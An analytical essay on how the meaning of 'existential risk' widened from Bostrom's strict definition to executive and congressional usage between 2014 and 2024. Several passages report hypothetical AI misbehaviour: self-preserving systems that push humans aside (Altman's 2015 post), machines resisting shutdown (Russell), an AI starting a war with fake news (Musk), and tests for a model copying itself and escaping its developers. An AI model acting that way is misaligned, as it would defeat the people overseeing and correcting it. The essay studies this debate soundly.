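# How the phrase "existential risk" widened in executive and policy speech, 2014 to 2024

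## What did "existential risk" mean to the researchers who defined it?

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, defined an existential risk in 2002 as a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of what it could have become. A small research field formed to study such risks, including asteroid strikes, nuclear war, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2014 and 2024, company leaders, legislators and heads of government began using the phrase for AI. Some used it as the researchers did, while others applied it to any disaster that kills a great many people, or to a threat to one company or one person.

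The strict sense of "existential risk" is the one researchers gave it. The wide sense covers events that kill or harm many people but from which humanity could recover. Many of these are mass-casualty events, which cause many deaths or injuries, whether or not the harm is global or permanent. Comparing the two senses takes some care because researchers agreed on the core of the strict sense but argued about borderline cases for twenty years.

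### Bostrom's grid

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) starts with a six-cell table that sorts risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group in danger: one person, a local group, or all of humankind. Intensity is how badly each member of the group would be harmed. People can recover from endurable harm or learn to live with it, while terminal harm kills them or cripples them so badly and irreversibly that they can't have the life they hoped for. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom marked the cell for global, terminal risks with an X and called this category existential risk. He defined it as risk where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently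 and drastically curtail its potential".

This sorting does not depend on probability. A risk of ending humanity belongs in the X cell whether it is likely or one in a million, and it only has to seem possible on the evidence available at the time. Bostrom counted the first atomic explosion as an existential risk because there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, although physicists now know that it could not have.

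The bar for severity, however, is very high. Bostrom excluded from the X cell a world war with conventional weapons, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, and a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. All would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from them. The least harm that a definition requires before an event counts can be called its severity floor. Bostrom's severity floor is irreversible ruin for all of humankind, so a death toll short of everyone does not meet it by size alone.

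The grid also shows two ways a later speaker could loosen the phrase. One is to keep the terminal intensity but apply it to a firm instead of humankind, as when someone calls a lawsuit an existential risk to a company. The other is to keep applying the phrase to humankind but lower the intensity, as when someone calls a very deadly but survivable pandemic existential.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) divided the grid more finely. Scope now extended to "pan-generational", meaning all or almost all future generations, and the worst severity became "crushing". The new definition covered two outcomes, "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Billions of people could remain alive throughout the second.

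Bostrom divided existential catastrophes into four classes. In human extinction, intelligent life from Earth ends prematurely. In permanent stagnation, people survive but never come near the limits of what technology could do for them, either because civilisation collapses for good or because, for example, a stable world regime blocks further invention. In flawed realization, they reach those limits but use the technology in a dismal way that can't be corrected; one of Bostrom's examples is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience. In subsequent ruination, a good and mature civilisation later wrecks its own prospects. Bostrom said that most earlier discussion had dealt only with extinction.

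The high threshold rests on an argument about the size of the future, which Bostrom took from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all later human history. He believed most people would judge the opposite. Bostrom calculated that if the Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, then 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives lie ahead. Lowering the risk of losing them by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save an expected 10⁸ lives, which is worth a hundred times as much as saving a million people. The calculation assumes that value adds up across lives and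 that a future life counts as much as a present one. Bostrom argued that other moral outlooks also favour preventing existential catastrophe, but conceded that the priority they give it may vary considerably. A reader who rejects the assumptions can still use the definition, but loses much of the reason for limiting it to permanent losses.

### Trajectory change

If the long future is what counts, extinction and permanent ruin are only the most extreme ways of damaging it. In the philosophy dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) proposed thinking about the world's "development trajectory", which one can picture as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness, culture and so on over time. A trajectory change is a lasting shift in those curves that need not involve any deaths. Beckstead's examples include the rise of Christianity and the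 drafting of the US Constitution. Different drafters would have written a different constitution, and a constitution is hard to alter once in place, whereas someone else would have invented the light bulb if Edison had not.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, later gave the picture a mathematical form. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, let v(t) stand for the value of humanity at time t and τ for the moment when humanity ends. The value of the whole future is then the area under the curve:

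V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average value over that span. Extinction next century would make τ tiny. An inescapable dystopia may leave τ unchanged but push v̄ to near zero or below. If one generation passes on slightly worse moral values and v̄ ends up 1% lower forever, the absolute loss could be enormous, but 99% of the value would remain, so the change would fall well outside Bostrom's "drastic destruction". Existential catastrophes are therefore one kind of trajectory change among many. A disaster that kills tens of millions but lets the curve return to its old path is neither an existential catastrophe nor a trajectory change.

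### Where the edges blur

The threshold for an existential catastrophe lies somewhere between a 1% loss and a total one, but Bostrom's wording does not specify where. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, tested the definition with two hypothetical dictatorships. In one, a regime takes over the Earth, makes rebellion impossible through close surveillance, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano starves the survivors. If existential catastrophe meant only extinction, the eruption would be the catastrophe, even though the takeover had done most of the damage long before. Bostrom's definition correctly counts the takeover as the catastrophe.

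The other dictatorship leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, which makes the definition hard to apply. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people have all the same reasons to prevent it. But it seems odd to call it one if humanity does escape, because the loss was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore defined an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of *expected* value, that is, the value of each possible future weighted by its probability. By this definition, the takeover is a catastrophe when it happens, even if humanity later escapes. The escape is a separate, immensely fortunate event, which they named an "existential eucatastrophe".

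Under the expected-value definition, an event can be an existential catastrophe even if humanity later recovers, as long as recovery was improbable when the catastrophe struck. The definition still excludes disasters from which people would be expected to rebuild.

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) again defined existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, and divided such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Ord deliberately left the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone and very little remain. In a 2020 forum post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Michael Aird proposed that the definition specify the "vast majority" of humanity's potential, and that smaller permanent losses be called "non-existential trajectory changes".

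Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gave the most exact treatment. Hilary Greaves, also an Oxford philosopher, used immediate and painless extinction as the measuring rod. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity dies out at once. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

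E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)]

where α is "a large fraction". Greaves suggested that α could be 90% and that 50% would also be reasonable, and regarded the looseness as a virtue, since the concept itself is loose to the same degree. One of her cases is a world dictatorship with about a 1% chance of overthrow. If "potential" means the best future still open to humanity, the takeover barely dents it, because the best future is still possible. Expected value falls by something like 99%, which is why Greaves concluded that talk of potential makes sense only as talk of expected value under another name.

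Her calculation also counts only the loss an event would cause, leaving out any loss it would merely reveal. If a dictatorship were secretly impossible to overthrow and the public found out years later, everyone's expectations would collapse at the discovery, but the catastrophe would have been the takeover. Her preferred version also restores the requirement that the loss be permanent. Without that requirement, a sadist who created an astronomical number of people and tortured them for a century would count as having caused an existential catastrophe, even if life then returned to normal.

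Ord thought an existential catastrophe might not require an event. Merely locking in the present state of civilisation could qualify, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state. He compared this to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but fixes a ruinous outcome in advance. The Convergence Analysis post pointed to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which humans lose control of the world without any single moment at which people agree that things have gone wrong. Greaves was more hesitant. She found it natural to treat the founding of the first self-sufficient settlement in space as an event, and a permanent failure to found one as a non-event. On that view, the failure would not be a catastrophe, though something that made it much more likely might be.

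Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, criticised the definition's vocabulary. "Terminal", in Bostrom's usage, includes harms that people survive. "Permanent" excludes from the definition a case in which civilisation is crippled for a billion years and then recovers. A transhumanist may see humanity's "potential" in ever greater technological power and an anarcho-primitivist in a return to hunting and gathering, and Torres found no fact that would settle their disagreement. Bostrom had already accepted part of this criticism. He held that the classes of flawed realization and subsequent ruination depend on value judgements, while extinction and stagnation do not.

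Torres added two counterexamples. In the first, humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser and kinder species, so *Homo sapiens* is extinct but nothing has gone wrong. In the second, digital minds copied from the brain of a religious extremist kill everybody and then flourish among the stars, which is a horrible outcome even though intelligent life from Earth has kept its potential. Torres tentatively proposed defining the threatened group as present humanity plus whatever future beings we care about. Neither counterexample supports calling a recoverable disaster existential.

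Torres observed in 2015 that writers in the field more often used "existential risk" to mean human extinction than Bostrom's broader notion. He cited the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described threats to "the existence of our entire species" on its website. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called "existential risk" jargon and advised people to say "extinction risk" wherever that would do, because everyone would understand it. Extinction risk is one part of existential risk in the strict sense. Even Greaves, who defended the broad concept, had some sympathy with the complaint that many of the outcomes it covers are not obviously about the existence of anything.

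By 2020, according to the Convergence Analysis post, writers on catastrophic risk were also using the phrase too broadly. The post said they were applying it to events that fall far short of destroying humanity's potential, and using it interchangeably with "global catastrophic risk". It warned of "concept creep", the gradual spread of a term for harm to milder or different cases.

### Global catastrophic risk

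Global catastrophic risk, a term that has been confused with existential risk, has a lower and vaguer threshold. It covers any risk of serious harm to humanity on a global scale, whether or not recovery is possible. The Global Challenges Foundation, which publishes reports on such dangers, acknowledges that no precise definition is universally accepted. *Collection of some definitions of global catastrophic risks (GCRs)* (Aird, 2020) records a rough guide under which 10 million deaths would qualify and 10,000 would not. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) sets the threshold much higher, at the death of about a tenth of the world's population, which today is some 800 million people. It also includes events that "have a comparable impact", in wording quoted by the news site Gizmodo.

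Global catastrophic risk is defined by the damage done, whereas existential risk is defined by what is left afterwards. In practice, researchers treat the two together. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reviews the work on both as a single literature.

There is also a reasonable argument against separating the two terms too sharply, which Beckstead made in a 2015 post for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Beckstead avoided both terms because people were already using them in different ways, and instead called a disaster with hundreds of millions of deaths a "level 1 event" and human extinction a "level 2 event". Beckstead pointed out that Bostrom's formal definition leaves open whether level 1 events pose an existential risk. That depends on whether civilisation would recover, and history offers little evidence. The two world wars and the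 1918 influenza each killed roughly 5% of humanity or less. The Black Death killed somewhere between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid scientific and social progress that a modern catastrophe might interrupt. Nobody fully understands why that progress began, so nobody can be sure it would restart. A long stall could also give an authoritarian regime time to entrench itself, or leave a weakened world exposed to the next disaster.

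Beckstead still guessed that recovery was significantly more likely than not. The argument works because level 1 events are much more probable than extinction. If such an event is twenty times as probable as extinction and carries a one-in-twenty chance that civilisation never recovers, it contributes as much to existential risk as extinction does. Those figures are only an illustration. Beckstead claimed only that the two risks were roughly similar in size, and left AI out of the comparison. So a speaker who links a terrible pandemic to existential risk is not necessarily misusing the phrase, but needs a reason beyond the death toll to think that humanity might fail to recover.

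### Misuse, misalignment and the cause of a catastrophe

All of these definitions describe outcomes without specifying who or what causes them, which became the central question in later policy disputes about AI. Misuse is harm done by people who deliberately use an AI system as a tool, for example to make a weapon. Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Misalignment can cause it, and so could a person who deliberately released a self-copying system with no means of recall.

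Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity might suddenly go extinct included both deliberate and accidental causes. Among them were the malicious release of self-replicating nanotechnology; a "doomsday virus" built by a tyrant, a terrorist or a lunatic; and a "badly programmed superintelligence" that turns the whole solar system into a calculating machine to solve a mathematical problem it was given. The last case would now be called misalignment. Bostrom used looser terms, such as "accidental misuse", and warned that the line between accident and intent can blur, as when a state builds a dangerous system on purpose and then sets it off by mistake. In the 2013 paper he returned to deliberate harm, imagining a discovery that gives very many individuals enormous destructive power. If no defence existed, he argued, someone would eventually use it, and civilisation could not last.

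Misuse can therefore be existential in the strict sense, and misalignment can be trivial, such as when a system pursues the wrong objective and introduces errors into a spreadsheet. The habit of associating misuse with limited disasters and misalignment with extinction rests on judgements about likelihood. Beckstead's Open Philanthropy post contains an early version, comparing purposeful misuse of advanced AI, which it described as a level 1 event or perhaps a harmful trajectory change, with extinction caused by a very powerful agent with misaligned values. Beckstead thought the misuse was arguably more likely and called this the most debatable of the comparisons. In a passage Beckstead quoted, Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the association between misalignment and extinction. People in stocked bunkers could survive a nuclear war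 or an engineered virus, but a hostile superintelligence could search for them. This is a serious argument about which causes are most likely to reach the strict threshold, but it does not change the threshold itself.

### Five test cases

The table shows how the main definitions differ in classifying five imaginary events. It assumes the dictatorship is bad enough to destroy most of the value of the future.

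| Event | Extinction? | Existential catastrophe, Bostrom | Existential catastrophe, Greaves | Global catastrophe, floor of 10 million deaths | Global catastrophe, floor of a tenth of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attack kills 5,000 people | No | No | No | No | No |
| A pandemic kills 100 million; the world recovers | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| A collapse kills 90% of people; recovery is uncertain | No | Only if recovery never comes | Only if recovery is improbable enough | Yes | Yes |
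| A permanent world dictatorship; few deaths | No | Yes | Yes | Not by deaths | Only by "comparable impact" |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attack is a mass-casualty event and, on Bostrom's first grid, a local terminal harm to its victims. It falls far short of every scholarly definition of existential risk, whether or not the attackers used AI. It is harder to say whether the pandemic counts as a global catastrophe, because its toll matches the upper estimate for the 1918 influenza but is little more than 1% of the people now alive. The pandemic is clearly not existential, because the scenario includes recovery.

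The definitions classify the collapse differently. Let q be the chance that civilisation never recovers, and suppose that failure to recover forfeits nearly everything while recovery restores it all. The expected loss is then roughly q. Under Greaves's definition, the collapse is an existential catastrophe if q exceeds the threshold α, which might be set at 50% or 90%. Under Bostrom's wording, the answer depends on what actually happens afterwards. Bostrom expected that even a total collapse would probably end in rebuilding, so anyone who predicts a permanent one needs to explain why. A collapse with a q of 10% still poses an existential risk, because it carries a one-in-ten chance of permanent ruin, even where it would be wrong to call it an existential catastrophe. Public speakers seldom distinguish between the two.

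The dictatorship may kill fewer people than the attack does, so a threshold of 10 million deaths includes the pandemic but excludes the dictatorship. Both definitions of existential catastrophe in the table do the reverse, because the dictatorship is permanent. Bostrom treated a decade of Nazi-style rule over the world as endurable and permanent enslavement as terminal. A milder regime that lasted for ever but made the future only slightly worse would be a trajectory change, not an existential catastrophe.

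## How did company leaders and officials use the phrase from 2014 to 2022?

Most of the famous early warnings about AI did not contain the words "existential risk". Elon Musk said "existential threat" in 2014 and "existential risk" in 2017, while Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Sam Altman made their best-known warnings without either phrase. None of them offered a definition, so readers have to infer the meaning from what each speaker thought was in danger and what he thought the danger came from.

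| Speaker | Phrase | Who or what is in danger | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, October 2014 | "Existential threat" | "Our" existence, with no further detail | AI that its makers can't control |
| Stephen Hawking, physicist, December 2014 | Neither | The human race | AI that redesigns itself and outpaces people |
| Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, January 2015 | Neither | Not stated | Very intelligent machines |
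| Sam Altman, technology investor, 2015 | Neither | Every human | AI with goals that ignore people |
| Gates, March 2016 | Neither | Not stated | A few people with control of a very intelligent system |
| Musk, July 2017 | "Existential risk" | Human civilisation | Several, including a war started by AI |
| Hillary Clinton, former US presidential candidate, 2017 | "Existential security threat" | Not stated | Machines that think for themselves |

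### Musk and Hawking in 2014

Musk was apparently worried about extinction before he spoke about it in public. According to *The control key* (2023), a magazine retrospective, he told Google's co-founder Larry Page that AI might replace people and make the species "irrelevant or even extinct". Page asked why that would matter, since machines that surpassed humans would be the next stage of evolution. He accused Musk of bias towards his own species, which Musk happily admitted. The argument took place by the end of 2013 but the account appeared a decade later, so hindsight may have affected the wording. If it is accurate, Musk's concern was in one respect narrower than Bostrom's, since he wanted to protect human beings, whereas Bostrom's definition could also cover Page's machines.

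In May 2014 the British newspaper the *Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, in which the scientists Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek (2014) warned that creating AI could be both the greatest event in human history and the last. In the near term they worried about weapons that choose their own targets, and after that about economic upheaval. Further ahead, they imagined machines that keep improving their own design until they can manipulate human leaders and invent weapons nobody understands. They argued that AI's short-term effects would depend on who controlled it and its long-term effects on whether anyone could control it, which is close to the later distinction between misuse and loss of control. "Existential risk" appears in the article only in the name of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of four institutes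 they credited with serious research on the problem. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the centre's advisory board (University of Cambridge, 2014).

Musk made his best-known remark on 24 October 2014, when an audience member asked him about AI at a centenary event for the aeronautics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He guessed that it was probably "our biggest existential threat". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, maybe national and international, so that "we don't do something very foolish". It also reports that he compared AI developers to the man in stories who summons a demon, confident that a pentagram and holy water will control it. He said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside the AI he had in mind.

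The demon story is about loss of control, since the man who summons the demon doesn't want the result. It is less clear how much harm Musk had in mind, because he didn't mention extinction or permanence or say whom "our" covered. Journalists took "our" to mean humanity, which is a natural reading but not Musk's wording. A Live Science headline used "Humanity's", and Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, wrote "to mankind".

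The better evidence that Musk used the phrase in its strict sense is circumstantial. In August 2014 he had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter, adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the week of the MIT talk, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reported that he had joined its advisory board several months earlier. So he had probably come across the researchers' definition, even if he didn't repeat it on stage.

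Hawking was blunter in December 2014, when a BBC interviewer asked him about an upgrade to his speech software and he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports his reasoning that such a system would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. He described extinction without using the word "existential". For balance, the BBC also included the views of Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected people to stay in charge for a decently long time but thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, sideline us or conceivably destroy us.

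### Gates and Altman

Gates's agreement with these warnings was vaguer than the headlines suggested. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints an exchange from a January 2015 Reddit question-and-answer session, in which a user asked him how much of an "existential threat" machine superintelligence would be. Gates placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" and said he agreed with Musk. He expected machines to take over many jobs first and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He did not use the questioner's phrase or say what might happen to anyone. The Week's *Bill Gates* nevertheless ran under a headline calling AI a threat to humans.

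In March 2016, a Reddit user asked Gates a similar question, and this time he named a cause. *Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reports that he said he shared Musk and Hawking's view that dangers arise "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence". This was a poor summary of their 2014 statements, which expressed a fear that nobody would be in control. Musk did also worry about concentrated control. KPBS's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* (2017) mentions his investment in an open-source AI project that he said would stop one company from controlling the technology. Permanent, ruinous rule by a few people would fit the strict sense of "existential risk", but Gates spoke only of "dangers in terms of power and eventually control".

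Altman came closest to the researchers' definition in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post he wrote before co-founding OpenAI. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was more certain to happen, but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe". He ranked the virus lower because some people would probably survive it, which is the reasoning behind Bostrom's severity floor.

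The machine in Altman's scenario has no ill will. He argued that most goals could make use of resources that people are using, and that a system trying to preserve itself might do better with no people around. He compared this to washing one's hands, which kills bacteria because they are in the way, not because anyone hates them. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, he had also learned that programs often satisfy their "fitness function", the quantity they try to optimise, in ways that nobody predicted. Researchers would now call this misalignment. Altman found it difficult to hold a strong opinion on whether such machines were ten or a hundred years away. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic, but the phrase "existential risk" does not appear in his post.

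### The argument reaches Washington

On 30 June 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, held a public debate on the subject. The invitation, ITIF's *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), contrasted the fear that computers could "threaten the very existence of mankind" with the view that such fears were "hyperbolic nonsense". When ITIF wrote up the event, it changed the title to *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*

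Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told the audience that even a five per cent chance of AI "wiping out the human race" would be a huge deal. InsideSources, a news site, also quoted him complaining that he could hardly appear in an article without two pictures of the Terminator. Russell argued that powerful machines need values aligned with those of humans, particularly if they work out how to avoid being turned off. He expected aligning them to be difficult, partly because people disagree about values.

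Robert Atkinson, ITIF's president, supported safety research but objected to how people talked about it. He wanted governments to double or triple spending on AI and feared that "doomsday scenarios" would cause funding to dry up. He scolded Soares and two other panellists for past statements suggesting to policymakers that "we could all die". His complaint is evidence of what the phrase meant at the time, because he, like Soares, took the warnings to be about everyone dying. They disagreed about whether to take that prospect seriously in public, but neither treated "existential" as a word for a large accident. The panel's estimates of when superhuman machines might arrive ranged from 5 to 150 years.

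Seventeen months later the subject came up in Congress, mostly as a joke. On 30 November 2016 Senator Ted Cruz chaired "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence", the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI. In his opening statement, which his office published in full, he warned that the United States might cede leadership in AI to China, Russia and other governments, with possible effects on national security. Later he asked whether anyone knew when Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, would go online. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, he also asked whether Musk's worry about the demon was justified.

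Eric Horvitz, who directed Microsoft's research lab, replied to the senators that there was a lot of hyperbole about AI, especially in Hollywood, and that nobody could build anything near Skynet with current technology. Shortly before Gates's Reddit session in January 2015, Horvitz had said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI posed great risks. But Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, reported that he wanted work now on basic questions such as how to stop systems from changing their own programming. He presented this as a question of ethics, though it is also about loss of control.

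Witnesses at a Senate hearing saw no imminent threat from AI, but all agreed that it was time to start thinking about the dangers, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness*. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, called existing systems "idiot savants" that could search only the space people set for them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, thought general AI might be "ten to a hundred years away" and told the senators that the biggest risk was losing the openness of AI research. The article adds that those at the hearing treated legal liability as more pressing, asking whether the programmer, the user or the software is to blame when an intelligent machine makes a mistake.

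The written evidence differed even more from Altman's blog post. Brockman told the subcommittee that Altman and Musk chaired OpenAI, but his statement didn't mention extinction. He asked for research funding, public contests to measure progress, and early attention to safety, which the internet's builders had left too late. Moore (2016) called for a "science of safety, dependability, and trust", because traditional ways of checking software don't fully work on systems that keep learning. Both drew on a White House report on AI from the previous month. Horvitz (2016), in *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote at length about how AI could save lives, for example by catching preventable hospital errors, which by the estimates he cited killed nearly 1,000 Americans a day.

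Brockman's silence is weak evidence about what OpenAI's leaders believed, because he was asking for research money and Atkinson had already explained why talk of doomsday might not help with that. It does suggest that a listener in the Senate in 2016 would have learned little about existential risk from the company whose chairmen had warned of it most loudly. Senator Bill Nelson did cite Musk at the hearing, but Inverse reported that he was quoting a prediction that robots would take people's jobs. Altman himself testified in the Senate in 2023.

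### Musk and Clinton in 2017

Musk used the researchers' phrase on 15 July 2017, while speaking to US state governors. When Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs, Musk replied that AI is "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization", according to e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. He contrasted it with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which harmed particular groups of people but not society as a whole. He said that regulators usually act years after the damage, which would be too late with AI.

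Musk came nearest to defining the term when he contrasted AI with car accidents. He distinguished them by scope, which is only half of what Bostrom required, but did not say that civilisation would be unable to recover. His phrase "too late" may mean that the harm would be irreversible, or only that regulators would miss their chance to prevent it.

Musk's examples don't settle the matter. He said people would not react until they saw robots killing people in the street. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports that he also imagined an AI starting a war with fake news and spoofed email accounts to raise the value of defence investments. If nobody asked for the war, this is misalignment, but most wars are less severe than Bostrom's definition requires. Musk may have meant the story only to show how an AI with no body could do harm. He then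 moved between extinction-level dangers and unemployment with little transition. In the transcript, "the scariest problem to me" directly follows a remark about robots outperforming everyone at work, whereas KPBS applied those words to AI in general. The KPBS article also uses "existential risk" in its headline and "existential threat" in its opening sentence, with no sign that the choice mattered.

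By September 2017, Elon Musk had tweeted that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Now, Elon Musk is predicting artificial intelligence will start World War III* (2017). He didn't call that war existential in the tweet.

Hillary Clinton, in her memoir *What Happened* (2017), wrote that Musk, Altman, Gates and Hawking had warned that AI "could one day pose an existential security threat". None of the four used that phrase in the warnings described here, and Gates had named no threat to anyone's existence. The word "security" matters because in security studies an existential threat is often a threat to the survival of a state. Clinton may have meant a threat to humanity, since she went on to mention films in which machines start thinking for themselves, or she may have been using the ordinary vocabulary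 of a former secretary of state; the passage is too short to tell. She was half joking about the subject, and recalled that her campaign staff had lived in fear that she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at an Iowa town hall.

### How close was this to the strict sense?

Hawking and Altman were clearly talking about human extinction, which meets the strict definition. Musk probably was too in 2014, given what he was reading and the people he associated with. It is less clear whether his speech to the governors referred to extinction, and nobody can say with confidence how much harm Gates or Clinton had in mind. So use of the phrase already did not closely follow the strict definition. Altman described an existential risk precisely without using the term, and Musk later applied it to something less definite.

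If these speakers departed from Bostrom, they did so mostly by not mentioning permanent tyranny or stagnation. Torres had noticed the same omission among researchers, so the speakers may have picked up the term as specialists used it. None of them called a survivable pandemic, a terrorist attack or a company's bad year existential. When they named a cause, it was usually an AI system that people could no longer control. Moore warned the senators that AI was "available to the bad guys too", but he was arguing for American leadership in the technology and did not link the warning to extinction.

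This is a small sample of famous people, and journalists chose many of the quotations because they were alarming. All the statements date from 2014 to 2017. They give a baseline for judging what executives and officials said from 2023 onwards, but they can't show whether the phrase's meaning had already begun to shift between 2018 and 2022.

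## What did executives and witnesses mean by it in 2023 and 2024?

In May 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, plainly used the phrase in its wide sense when he told a business audience that existential risk means a great many people harmed or killed. Most of the other executives and scientists who made prominent statements that year reserved their gravest warnings for human extinction or machines taking control of humanity's future. But in front of legislators they spent much of their time on dangers that humanity would survive, and their listeners sometimes treated the two kinds of danger as the same.

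By 2023, senators took the subject more seriously than they had in 2016, when they mostly joked about it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring a Senate Judiciary subcommittee had begun a series of hearings on regulating such systems.

### Altman's worst fears

Sam Altman testified on 16 May 2023 beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of current AI methods. The chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, read out the line from Altman's 2015 blog post about "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He called that his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman what his was.

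Blumenthal's suggestion that Altman may have meant job losses does not fit the sentence, because Altman's post was about human extinction. Blumenthal had already told the hearing that the displacement of millions of workers was perhaps his biggest nightmare, so he seems to have read that worry into Altman's sentence. He may also have been offering Altman a gentler reading.

Altman didn't correct him. He predicted that AI would significantly affect employment but that the jobs of the future would be better, and he asked the senators to think of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, as "a tool, not a creature". That described GPT-4 fairly, but the 2015 warning was about a much more powerful machine. Montgomery talked about retraining workers. Marcus also answered on jobs, but then told the chairman that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst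 fear actually is".

Altman replied that his worst fear was that the AI industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He thought this could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He did not say who would suffer the harm, how many would die or whether anyone could repair the damage. His answer could describe either human extinction or a wave of election disinformation, which he named later in the hearing as one of his greatest concerns.

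Two weeks later Altman signed a statement about extinction, so his testimony isn't good evidence that he had come to expect something milder than he did in 2015. He may have thought the Senate was the wrong place to raise the subject unprompted. When Marcus said near the end that the hearing had barely covered long-term risk, Altman replied that it was appropriate to have spent most of the time on current risks, but asked the senators to think about more capable systems too. Blumenthal mentioned that the two of them had talked privately, and agreed that such dangers might be closer than many people appreciated.

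Senator John Kennedy explicitly raised extinction. He asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community "intentionally or unintentionally could use artificial intelligence to kill all of us", and then to name two or three reforms. His scenario sets a strict severity floor, the death of everyone, and covers both deliberate attack and accident. Altman took it seriously and proposed safety tests aimed at Kennedy's hypothesis, such as checking whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developers' computers. This answer about testing was Altman's clearest link between AI and everyone's death, and in it he referred to Kennedy's words instead of using his own.

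### Schmidt, the extinction statement and Clifford

Schmidt spoke eight days later, on 24 May, at a *Wall Street Journal* conference for chief executives in London. He called his concern about AI existential, and defined existential risk as "many, many, many, many people harmed or killed". He thought AI systems might soon discover new kinds of biology, or unknown flaws in software that attackers could exploit. He wanted people to be ready to stop "evil people" from misusing them.

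Taken literally, Schmidt's definition sets almost no minimum severity. It does not require the harm to be worldwide, to come from a single event or to last. It would not exclude road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year, although Musk had used car accidents in 2017 as an example of a harm that is not existential. Schmidt's saying "many" four times suggests that he was thinking of something far larger, and a remark on a conference stage can't be expected to be as precise as a philosophy paper. Still, he presented it as a definition. An executive who adopted it would count as existential both a severe pandemic and a conventional world war, which Bostrom had expressly excluded.

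Schmidt also differed from Hawking in 2014 and Altman in 2015 on the cause of the risk. They feared machines that nobody could control, while in Schmidt's examples the machines do what their users want and the users cause the harm.

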